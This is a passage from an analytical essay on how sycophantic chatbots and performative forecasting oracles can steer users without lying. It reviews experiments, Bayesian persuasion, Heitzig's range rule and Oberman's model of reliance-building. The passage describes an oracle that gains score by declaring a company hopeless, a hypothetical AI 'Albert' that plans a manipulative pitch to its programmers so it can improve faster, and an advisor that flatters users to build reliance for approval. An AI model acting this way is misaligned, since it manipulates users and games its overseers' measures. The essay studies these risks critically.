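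These users were naive in that they assumed the bot was picking at random. When the bot could also invent facts, it misled more of them the more often it pleased them. A bot that pleased them every time left half of them certain of the false view, because its replies no longer depended on the truth. Restricting the bot to true facts helped, but false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even when the bot tried to please in only one round in ten. The calculated rate of false certainty at these settings is about 15% for a truthful bot that always pleases, compared with under 1% for an impartial one.

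All the users start undecided and reason in the same way, so the 15% who go wrong differ from the rest only in their luck in the early rounds.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reached a similar result with equations borrowed from physics. In their model, the strength of the feedback is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. If neither view is favoured at the start, the user's scepticism prevails while the feedback is weak. Above a critical strength, her belief settles at one of two extremes and is hard to shift. They found that better information could correct the beliefs of a user misled by a bot that makes things up, but that a bot which cherry-picks true evidence is harder to counter because the evidence becomes part of the feedback.

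Both models leave out most of a real person's life. The nurse has colleagues, a bank balance and her own experience of the ward, whereas the simulated user learns only from the bot. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too strong, since a stubborn person who ignored the bot would be safe from it. The model still shows that users can become certain of something false without being told anything false or reasoning badly. The naive users' only mistake was to believe that the bot chose what to tell them at random.

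### Users who know about the bias

In a second set of simulations, Chandra and colleagues tried to correct that mistaken belief by warning the user that the bot might choose its replies to please her. She knew how the bot chose such replies but not how often it did so, and she began by treating every rate as equally likely. After each reply, she updated both her view of vaccines and her estimate of that rate.

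Warned users went wrong much less often, but the warning did not remove the effect. With a bot that could invent facts, the increase in errors was significant when the bot pleased the user in 10% to 50% of rounds. At higher rates the increase shrank, because constant agreement revealed what the bot was doing. With a bot limited to true facts, the increase was significant at every rate from 20% upwards. The truthful bot misled warned users more effectively than the inventing one, probably because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions.

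Her uncertainty about the rate matters. Suppose she knew that the bot always reported the more welcome of two facts. A welcome fact would then multiply her odds by about 1.31 instead of 1.5, since she would probably have heard one even if her view were false. An unwelcome fact would count double, because it would mean that both facts were against her. With this correction, a user who states the false view moves towards the truth by about 0.12 per round on average, which is faster than with an impartial bot. So on average even constant selection does no harm in this model if the user knows that it is constant. A real user is unlikely to know how often a chatbot picks facts to please her, and the company that trained it may not know either.

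Real people may also notice the bias and not mind. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept using it. In research that Chandra and colleagues cite, some users became sceptical when they noticed flattery, but others thought it was a good thing.

### A guessing game with even numbers

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested selection on 557 people using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people's first guess in this kind of task is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

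In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The examples fitted the true rule, so the chatbot did not mislead anyone about whether a sequence was valid. The groups differed in how the chatbot picked the examples.

| How the chatbot picked examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
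|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about picking | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot with instructions to be enthusiastic and make them feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

Users of the default chatbot, which had not been told to agree with anyone, did about as badly as those who saw only confirming examples. Someone who guesses that the rule is "up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns almost nothing but feels that the guess has passed a test. A random example such as 14-2-40 would have ruled out the guess at once. Random examples, chosen without regard to the user's guess, even worked better than examples chosen to contradict it.

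Batista and Griffiths also proved that rational users in this position can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth on average. Suppose the probability that a user states a hypothesis equals her belief in it, and the bot then invents an example to fit the one she stated. The examples will follow exactly the pattern she already expected, so on average her belief in each hypothesis doesn't change. But each user grows more and more certain of something. If 100 such users start out giving the truth a 20% chance, about 20 will end up sure of the truth and about 80 sure of something false.

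The participants' task was abstract, took about five minutes, and had low stakes. The comparison between random examples and the default chatbot was also exploratory, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. The gap in discovery is still far too large to be due to chance, but nobody knows how much of it would remain in a conversation about someone's career.

### A prosecutor who reports everything

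Economists studied how people select among truths long before chatbots. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result.

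If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge convicts nobody, and if he finds out the whole truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of those 60 is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still has no better response to the evidence.

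Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor, because the judge's average estimate of the probability of guilt across all the defendants must remain 30%. He works within this limit by leaving her certain that 40 defendants are innocent, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. The evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about 70 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and 40 of the innocent, and she would have been right about the same number without any evidence, by acquitting everyone.

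The prosecutor never lies and never withholds a finding, so his influence comes entirely from choosing what to investigate. The nurse, unlike the judge, chooses her own questions. But when she asks whether retraining is worth it, the oracle decides whether to look up salaries, drop-out rates or how people feel five years later. A company that wanted to recruit her could influence that choice and still have the oracle report everything it found.

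### Drift without a destination

The prosecutor wants the judge to reach a particular conclusion, but Chandra and colleagues point out that the pleasing bot isn't trying to convince its user of either view and only validates what she has just said. If she becomes certain, that is a by-product of the conversation.

By the engineers' definition, the pleasing bot controls the match between its reply and her opinion, because it detects her stated view and picks the fact that fits it best. Her opinion ten rounds later plays no part in the choice. Similarly, a taxi driver who turned at every junction towards whatever his passenger was looking at would have full control of the car, but nobody would have chosen where it ended up.

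This exposes a gap in the test that used the nurse's promotion. If she began to ask hopefully about senior posts, a pleasing oracle would start finding encouraging truths about them. The test would correctly show that the oracle had no plan to get her out of nursing, but it would not show that the same oracle could have made her nearly certain in April that she had to leave and in June that she should stay.

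Whether this counts as steering depends partly on how one defines the word. If steering means influence toward an intended result, the prosecutor steers and the bot doesn't. This definition is close to how people use the word for ships and cars. It also implies that two users could become falsely certain of the same thing after seeing the same selected facts, yet only one would have been steered, because someone intended the result only in that case.

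A better reason not to call this steering is that the bot only amplified a view the user already held, so perhaps she steered herself. This argument has some force for the nurse, whose suspicion that the ward is making her ill rests on years of working there. If she is right, a bot that tells her only truths she likes will even get her to the truth faster. But the simulated users started undecided, with no view to amplify, and their first statement was effectively a coin toss. A process that turns a coin toss into 99% confidence gives the user a direction that came from neither her nor the evidence, which is steering in the minimal sense of influence that gives a life a direction.

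The consent and autonomy views can lead to the same verdict. The user asked for evidence about vaccines, and evidence selected according to her opinion is a worse answer than she had reason to expect. She would probably also disown her certainty if she saw how it came about, though users who like being flattered might not.

Companies' published rules for their chatbots cover the prosecutor more clearly than the bot. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, barred the assistant from steering the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed selective emphasis and omission among the ways of doing so. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that Claude never tries to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. The pleasing bot has no agenda and isn't trying to create a false impression, so it could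 comply with both rules while misleading 15% of its users. Other parts of the documents cover it better because they don't depend on an aim. OpenAI wanted attention to each view to be proportionate to the evidence, and Anthropic asks for balanced perspectives where relevant. The OpenAI wording is from an earlier version of the document, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised around five core values in October 2026.

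Real chatbots may not even aim to please. The usual explanation for their agreeableness is that training rewards approval. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models defer to a user's false claims even when no approval is at stake. The models also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources, and some of the same internal components support both behaviours. They conclude that this kind of sycophancy arises from a useful habit of learning from what the model reads, combined with giving the user's word too much weight. Their evidence concerns false claims, but if the same habit affects which true facts a chatbot selects, the chatbot could push its users without aiming to please them.

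### Telling relevance from agreement

A test for this kind of steering should check whether the choice of facts depends on the user's opinion. If she had stated a different view, the pleasing bot would have given her a different fact from the same two headlines, while the impartial bot would have given the same reply.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest a practical version, in which a user who is still undecided starts several separate conversations and leans slightly in a different direction in each. If the bot's evidence shifts to match her leaning each time, the bot is probably sycophantic. The comparison of the twins did not detect the oracle that told each of them the truths she already liked, but this test would if each twin asked again while pretending to hold the other's opinion.

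The test needs some care, because an oracle should adapt its answers to what the person asking cares about. The twin who values security has more reason to hear about pensions than the nurse who wants interesting work. But an answer that changes with her guess about the facts is merely agreeable. A question often reveals both what she cares about and what she guesses. When the nurse asks whether it is normal to cry after a shift, she shows that she cares about her health and suspects something is wrong.

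A question's wording alone may even limit which truths the user hears. Batista and Griffiths cite research on web searches in which people typed "caffeine health risks" rather than asking about caffeine's effects in general. The search engine returned results about risks, and the people didn't notice how narrow their request had been. An oracle that answered 200 narrow questions literally could leave the nurse with a one-sided picture even if it ignored her opinions.

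### Whether a complete answer is possible

If the problem is that an honest oracle selects which facts to report, it might avoid this by telling the nurse everything. That is possible in the two-headline model, where a bot that reported both facts would have nothing to select. The user would also approach the truth twice as fast as with an impartial bot that reported only one.

Outside the model, a chatbot isn't limited to a list of two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a system that could produce only true statements could still mislead by cherry-picking. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness, separates a narrow standard from a broad one. The narrow standard forbids falsehoods and almost never obliges a system to reveal anything. The broad one also forbids using true statements to mislead, but it is too vague to enforce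 easily. *Truthful AI* compares the ideal to soundness and completeness in logic. A sound system would state only truths, and a complete one would state any truth if someone asked the right question.

Even with that kind of completeness, the nurse would get only a selection of the facts, because she would have to know what to ask. If an oracle volunteered everything about retraining, she would read only the first page of its 400-page answer, so whatever determined the order would determine what she learned. As the prosecutor example shows, a full report of the findings does not prevent selection if someone else chose what to investigate.

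A chatbot doesn't have to report everything it finds. The impartial bot leaves out half, and almost all of its users still end up believing the truth, because what it leaves out doesn't depend on what they think. Picking at random works for headlines or triples of even numbers, where any example is as relevant as the next. It would work badly for the nurse, whose oracle has to judge which truths about physiotherapy are relevant. That judgement can be slanted, though not necessarily towards her opinion. Anthropic also allows some selection out of kindness. If someone asks whether they could have prevented a pet's death, Claude may emphasise that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time. That seems right for one grieving owner, but if the nurse's oracle did the same with every sad question she asks in eight months, it could end up always favouring the more comforting fact.

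She can counter this herself by asking follow-up questions, as *Truthful AI* recommends, but some work much better than others. If she asks whether the oracle picked a fact in order to convince her of something, a pleasing oracle can truthfully say no. Asking whether a day of independent research would change her mind would be more useful, because an honest oracle would then have to consider what it left out.

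The nurse can also ask the oracle for its overall estimate. The bot in the model reports only facts and never says how likely it thinks either view is. An honest oracle has to give its real degree of confidence when asked, so if she asks how likely someone like her is to finish the course, it can't just cite one encouraging statistic. This works for questions with a factual answer, provided that her opinions haven't distorted the oracle's own beliefs, as they might if it gives a user's word too much weight.

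## Forecasts that change what they predict

When the nurse asks for a single probability, the oracle no longer has to choose among facts, and usually only one figure matches its beliefs. But some events depend on how people respond to the forecast, and then the oracle can honestly give any of several figures.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Announcing 10% would make the chance of success 10%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. Announcing 80% would also come true, but that forecast is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower figure would start a drift towards 90% or 10%.

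Accuracy therefore doesn't tell the oracle which figure to announce, and whoever makes that choice largely decides what happens to the company. All three figures meet the same condition:

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

Here B is the company's success, A is everything known about the company beforehand, and p is the figure the oracle announces. In words, once people have heard p, the probability of success is p. A self-fulfilling answer is a forecast that comes true because someone gave it. The founder could receive one that ruins her or one that makes her rich.

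### An old problem in economics

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves because they influence the events they describe. *Performative Prediction* traces the later debate back to him. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

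Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. When the forecast is a single probability, the resulting chance can't be below 0% if the oracle announces 0%, or above 100% if it announces 100%. So if the resulting chance changes smoothly as the announced figure rises, the two must be equal at some point.

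This proves that there is at least one correct forecast, but there may be several, as the founder's case shows. There may be none if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, if an employee always leaves when a forecast puts her chance of staying at 50% or more, and always stays when it puts the chance lower, any figure she hears will be wrong.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines this as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. Research in this field confirms that accuracy is a weak guide to which forecast to give. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a forecaster can pass very demanding tests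 of calibration and still do as badly as possible on the loss it was supposed to reduce.

Rewarding a system for accuracy can even reward dishonesty. Suppose the founder's oracle loses points equal to the squared gap between its forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Normally the best policy under this rule is to report the real probability. In Heitzig's worked example, an accurate forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09 points. But announcing 0% would lower the company's chance to 5%, and the expected loss would be only 0.05. The oracle would therefore do better by wrongly declaring the company hopeless, because a company that almost certainly fails is easier to predict. Wrongly declaring success certain would have the same expected loss of 0.05.

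*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the problem extends beyond this example. Under reasonable assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never one that remains true after people hear it. An honest oracle would not announce 0%, because it would not believe that figure once it had announced it, but it could still announce 10%, 80% or 90%.

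### A range fixed by a rule

Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence the founder, since people consult an oracle because they want its answers to affect what they do. But he worries that when several answers are consistent, a capable system could learn to choose among them to bring about results it prefers. He therefore proposes to remove the system's choice.

Under his proposal, the oracle reports a range of probabilities. If the only requirement is that the actual chance fall within the range after people hear it, the oracle still has to choose, because a range containing only 10% and a range containing only 90% both pass. The range from 0% to 100% also always passes, but the founder would learn nothing from it.

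Heitzig adds two requirements. The result must still fall within the range whichever part of the range a reader settles on and acts on, and the range must be no wider than those results require. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that there is exactly one smallest range that meets both requirements, so the oracle has nothing left to choose.

If the answer has to be an unbroken range and people react smoothly, the range usually lies between the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer and a second figure. That figure is found by starting with the first, working out what the chance would be after announcing it, and repeating the process until the figure stops changing. In Heitzig's worked example, the founder has a 40% chance if she hears nothing. Announcing 40% would lower her chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and the sequence continues through 17% and 14% towards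 10%. The oracle would therefore report 10% to 40%.

That range leaves out 90%, even though a forecast of 90% would also come true. Heitzig's second rule treats all the self-fulfilling figures alike and gives a range of 10% to 90%. He leaves open which rule is better. The table uses his formula for how the founder responds, which assumes that a wide range unsettles her.

| What the oracle announces | Chance of success afterwards |
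|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 40% | About 22% |
| 10% to 90% | About 41% |

The first rule nearly halves her chance compared with silence, while the second barely changes it. So on the outcome view, a range can steer her almost as much as a single number can. Heitzig would accept this, since he never set out to remove influence, but the people who pick the rule are still making a decision that matters. They have much less power than an oracle that makes a new choice each time, because they must settle on one rule before they know who will ask, so they can't use it to favour one founder and ruin her competitor.

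The rule takes away the range of actions that a controller needs, but only if the oracle's estimates are sound, because an oracle could also shift the range by misjudging how people would react. Such misjudgements would be hard to catch, since only the answer the oracle gives can be compared with what happens. Heitzig lists estimating people's reactions to all the other answers as an unsolved problem.

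Other researchers also take the choice away from the predictor. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose a design of the same name. They would ask the system how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice among answers to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. One of these criteria may be a preference for the safer answer. That would suit a forecast about a bank run, but it openly gives the selection an aim, which Heitzig's rule avoids.

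### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

An older proposal avoids self-fulfilling answers by having an oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an oracle that can earn a reward only on rare occasions when an automated system hides its answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the forecast. At all other times people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing, so its best policy is to predict as if no one will read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this removes the oracle's incentive to influence the real world, because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects its reward.

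Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and people saw a forecast of 6, it earned 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true for that company once people saw it was 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts, but not on the ones people read.

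*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking how likely an event would be if the system's output were immediately deleted. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false as soon as the person reads the answer. The founder knew when she asked that she would read it, so if the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the oracle has described a situation that won't occur.

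His objection is convincing when someone wants to know what will happen, but less so when she wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. If the founder learns that she will run out of cash in March if nothing changes, she can cut her spending in January. She will be glad that the forecast for March turns out to be wrong.

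Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't remove influence either. If the oracle gives the company a 40% chance on that assumption, the investors in Heitzig's example could still react as they would to any other 40% forecast. Both this approach and Heitzig's proposal remove the oracle's discretion, but only his requires the answer to be true once people have read it.

The design also works only if nobody asks the same question elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the first oracle's answer disappears and the user asks a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which she has read the second's answer. The same problem would arise for the nurse if a rival oracle were always available, as it did in measuring one oracle's influence against another's.

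### The effect of a prediction nobody has seen

In these examples people react to a number. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI had supposedly already predicted their choice, and Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew their choice couldn't change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore paid a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contained.

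Many participants left the dollar anyway. In the first two studies, the comparison groups heard that a random device had filled the box. The third study used imagined situations with no money at stake. In one, a company had already decided whether to hire the participant, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, so turning down another company's interview could no longer affect that decision.

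| Study | Random device or no predictor | AI predictor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, boxes | 26.0% | 41.0% | Not tested |
| Second study, boxes | 15.3% | 42.0% to 45.0% | Not tested |
| Third study, imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The percentages show how many choices gave up the guaranteed benefit. Across the first two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39. An eight-message chat with the supposed predictor made no difference. Ignorance about AI did not explain the effect, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar.

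Human experts had a somewhat stronger effect than the AI, so the effect is not specific to machines. Some participants said they thought such predictions were more acceptable coming from a person. A manager with twenty years on wards who tells the nurse that nurses like her never last may influence her more than any prediction from the oracle.

Naito and Shirado's explanation is that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has already predicted. These people reason that if they are the sort of person who takes one box, the AI will have predicted that and filled the box. Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational, and Naito and Shirado don't say that it is. But someone who reasons this way ignores the two possible outcomes in which the AI's prediction is wrong.

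In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. They did so more often as the rounds went on, and the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the change may be ordinary learning, though, because anyone in that group who took only Box B found it empty and had good reason to take both next time. It is more telling that 30.6% of them still took only Box B in the last round, after the AI's predictions had repeatedly failed to match their choices.

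None of these studies used a real predictor, and participants chose before they saw a prediction. The experiments therefore show how believing in a predictor can affect people's choices, but leave open how people would respond to a forecast they could read before choosing.

### Whether foreseeing a reaction is manipulation

The founder's oracle has to predict how people would react to each possible answer before it can give an accurate one. One argument is that this ability alone makes it a manipulator. That argument comes from *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a forum discussion about an imaginary AI named Albert. Albert learns that a rival AI will soon overtake it, so it wants its programmers to let it improve faster. It prepares an accurate, neutral slide presentation but predicts that this won't persuade them. It then works out a second version that echoes horror films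 they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth, and it predicts that this one will succeed.

A participant called VAuroch denied that using neutral slides would avoid manipulation. Even presenting the same truths as slides instead of plain text would count, if Albert knew that the reaction would be different. In general, VAuroch wrote, someone who can reliably predict your actions from its responses "cannot help but manipulate you". The argument has four steps:

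1. The system knows what you will do after each response it could give, including silence.
2. It has to give one of them.
3. Whichever it gives, it knowingly helps to bring about what you do next.
4. Knowingly bringing about what someone does, by what you tell them, is manipulation.

The first three steps hold for a good enough predictor, but the fourth fails because it treats foreseeing an effect as intending it. A doctor who tells a patient that his tumour is malignant may know that he will cry. She would tell him the same thing if she expected him to take it calmly, so his tears play no part in her reasons. Another doctor picks the most frightening true statistics because she wants the patient to join her drug trial. If she expected those figures to leave him unmoved, she would pick others. Both doctors foresee the patient's reaction, but only the second chooses what to say in order to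 cause it. Without that distinction, giving news to a close friend whose reaction you can predict would count as manipulation, and the word would no longer separate Albert's two presentations.

VAuroch could appeal to Kelley's account of action, on which foreseen side effects count as aims. This is partly right. Suppose the first doctor knows two equally accurate ways to break the news, and knows that one of them will make the patient refuse treatment. If she uses that one, she can't excuse herself by saying she only meant to inform him, because foreseeing his refusal makes her responsible for the choice. But she should be accused of indifference, since she would still not be trying to make him refuse.

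Other participants wanted to forbid Albert from ever simulating how to manipulate people. An oracle could answer questions about rents without predicting anyone's reaction, but the founder's question is partly about a reaction, so the oracle would have to predict it.

This also complicates the test with the two doctors. An honest oracle would give the founder a different figure if it expected her investors to react differently, because a different figure would then be true. So for forecasts of this kind, the test should be whether the oracle would switch between equally accurate answers to get a different reaction. If only one figure would still be accurate after the investors react to it, an honest oracle has no other answer to switch to.

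Bengio and colleagues describe an outward sign of intention, which is reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. One nurse's resignation isn't such a sign, because nurses often resign. But if an oracle had several consistent forecasts for each of a thousand nurses, and always announced the one that sent the nurse to the same employer, chance would be a very poor explanation.

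### "Will I still be in this job next year?"

Suppose the nurse asks this in the sixth month. The figures here are invented. If she never read an answer, she would have a 60% chance of staying. If the oracle forecasts 80%, she stops looking at job adverts and applies for a senior post, which raises her chance to 80%. If it forecasts 20%, she sees no point in applying and begins to detach herself from the ward, and her chance falls to 20%. A forecast of 50% would also prove accurate, but only precariously.

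On the outcome view's measure, the answer "80%" has an influence of 0.2 and "20%" has an influence of 0.4. Two honest oracles could therefore leave her with chances that differ by 60 percentage points, with both forecasts true. Her request doesn't settle the matter on the consent view either, because she asked for a true forecast and there were three. Whatever selected one of them went beyond what she had asked for.

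If the oracle chose 80% because it thought she would be happier on the ward, it would be using her reaction as a means, as the second doctor did, even if its motive was kind. If it simply announced the first consistent figure it calculated, it would have no such aim, but the accident of which figure came first could still decide where she worked.

Heitzig's first rule would give her a range of 60% to 80%. If her chance without an answer were 45%, the same rule would give 20% to 45%, so a small error about a nurse near the 50% mark could reverse the message. Heitzig regards a jump at that point as correct, because people who start on different sides of it have different outcomes. His even-handed rule would give 20% to 80%, which seems more useful to her if she knows why the range is so wide. Otherwise, she might think the oracle has little information about her, when the range is wide because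 the outcome depends heavily on how she responds.

On the autonomy view, the question itself is doubtful, because whether she stays is partly for her to decide and a forecast could lead her to treat her own decision as a fact to look up. She can avoid this by asking for forecasts that are conditional on what she does. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recommends such forecasts as a safer alternative and shows how to reward systems for making them honestly, although so far only in a toy environment. She could ask how likely she is to get the senior post if she applies, or how likely the ward is to close if she stays. A low figure for the senior post might still hurt her confidence at the interview, but it wouldn't be a prediction about whether she would apply.

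## An advisor whose user stops checking

A forecast can change what the nurse does only if she acts on it, and her readiness to act on the oracle's answers may change over eight months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies this kind of change with a mathematical model of a system that can only talk.

His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows its route turn by turn and could not find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places, and the assistant hasn't lied to her, but she has lost the habit of overruling it.

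People often defend oracles by pointing out that anyone is free to ignore them. Oberman accepts this for any single answer, but the driver gets hundreds of answers from her assistant and ignores fewer of them over time.

### How reliance grows

In Oberman's model, reliance is a number between 0 and 1. If the driver's reliance is 0.3, she does what the assistant recommends in 30% of rounds, and in the other 70% she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance changes:

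next reliance = (1 − *d*) × reliance + *e* × (1 − reliance)

Here *d* is the share of her existing reliance that fades in a round, and (1 − reliance) is the headroom, or the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. *e* is the share of that headroom that the latest message turns into reliance. If her reliance is 0.20, nothing fades, and a flattering message has an *e* of 0.01, her reliance rises to 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.208. If every message has the same effect and some reliance fades each round, her reliance settles at *e*/(*e* + *d*), which is one half when the two are equal.

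Oberman calls this rule a caricature. Its main feature is that the advisor's messages change how much the next message counts, which defeats a common kind of safety check. Suppose an inspector certifies on launch day that users ignore the assistant, and then checks that no message moves their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message will pass, because reliance is defined as the most a message can move them. A message can also build reliance while recommending the route the driver would have chosen herself, so an inspector who looked only for changed routes would miss the growing reliance.

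### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the best result she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. To calculate it, he assumes the advisor sends the messages that are worst for her, then finds her best plan against them.

In each round of his smallest example, a person chooses between a hard task, worth 1 to her, and an easy one, worth 0. Without the advisor, she always does the hard task. If her reliance is 0.3 and the advisor keeps recommending the easy task, she still does the hard one in 70% of rounds, so she can guarantee herself 0.7 a round. If the advisor always recommended the hard task, she would do it every round. Her guarantee would still be 0.7, because she would do the easy task in 30% of rounds if the advisor switched to recommending it.

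Oberman measures the advisor's power with the total variation distance, the same measure by which the nurse's oracle had an influence of 0.45. But he takes the largest distance that any series of messages could produce, whether or not the advisor sends them.

### The kindly master

This idea of power comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an ancient Roman view of freedom that philosophers call republican. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) describes a choice as a row of doors. Isaiah Berlin thought a person was free if all the doors were open. Pettit adds that no doorkeeper can have the power to shut one whenever he likes. The Romans held that a slave with a kind master was still unfree, because he could do as he wished only while the master stayed kind.

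*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea of domination to AI. It quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. On this view, the capacity to steer someone matters even if nobody uses it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a case that supports the view. A slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so he suffers less interference every year. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be getting freer, which seems wrong because he has only become better at living with a master.

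William Paley objected in 1785 that this kind of freedom is only security against interference. If so, a master who will almost certainly never interfere should be nearly as good as no master. Republicans reply that improving the master's character and reducing his power both make interference unlikely, but only reducing his power makes him less of a master. The same choice arises for the driver's assistant. Testing its character makes bad directions less likely, but doesn't restore the driver's ability to get home if the directions become bad.

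Another objection is that the view seems to condemn all trust, since any friend or doctor whose word we accept could mislead us. The republican answer is that only uncontrolled power makes us less free. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that a choice is free to the extent that nobody has the uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. A doctor's power is controlled, because doctors have to answer to a regulator and to the courts. In an example of Pettit's that the encyclopedia entry repeats, Andrea gives Bob power over her on her own terms when she hands him the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, however much she pleads.

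An honest oracle fits this theory less well than the driver's assistant does. Pettit counts three things as interference: removing an option, penalizing it, and misrepresenting it. The nurse's oracle can't do the first two, and it can't lie. But it could perhaps misrepresent an option by selecting what to say about it, because Pettit counts manipulating how someone understands an option as misrepresenting it.

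But Lovett and Pettit also require protection that would hold even if the powerful party's wishes changed. If the oracle is honest only because its owner wants it to be, the owner is like the kindly master, because the owner could end that honesty with a software update. Only a person or an organised group can dominate, and the oracle may have no will. So an aimless oracle that nobody could alter or exploit would dominate no one, however much the nurse relied on it, although by Oberman's measure, she could still have lost power.

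### When it pays to build reliance

To find out when an advisor would build reliance on purpose, Oberman assumes that its reward in each round is the user's approval. The advisor can send a plain answer, which is as useful as possible and builds no reliance, or an engaging or flattering message, which is slightly less useful. The second kind immediately lowers approval by 0.1 but raises reliance by 1% of the remaining headroom.

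The advisor may still gain, because a user who relies on it second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. In the example, approval in each round rises by the amount of her reliance. The advisor also discounts the future, so a point of approval in the next round is worth 0.95 of a point now.

The first reliance-building message raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, so it adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. With no decay, the total is:

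0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.19

The first reliance-building message gains the advisor 0.19, more than the 0.1 the advisor gives up by sending it. Later messages gain less because there is less headroom, *h*, left to convert. The gain is 0.19 × *h*, which exceeds 0.1 only while *h* is above about 0.53, so the advisor does best to build reliance until it reaches about 0.47. Each message leaves 99% of the headroom, so this takes 64 rounds. After that, the best policy is to give plain answers forever.

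If reliance returns to zero after each session, the advisor has only until the session ends to make up its losses. The table follows from Oberman's formulas.

| Length of session | Later gain from the first such message | Best number of such messages | Reliance they build |
|---|---|---|---|
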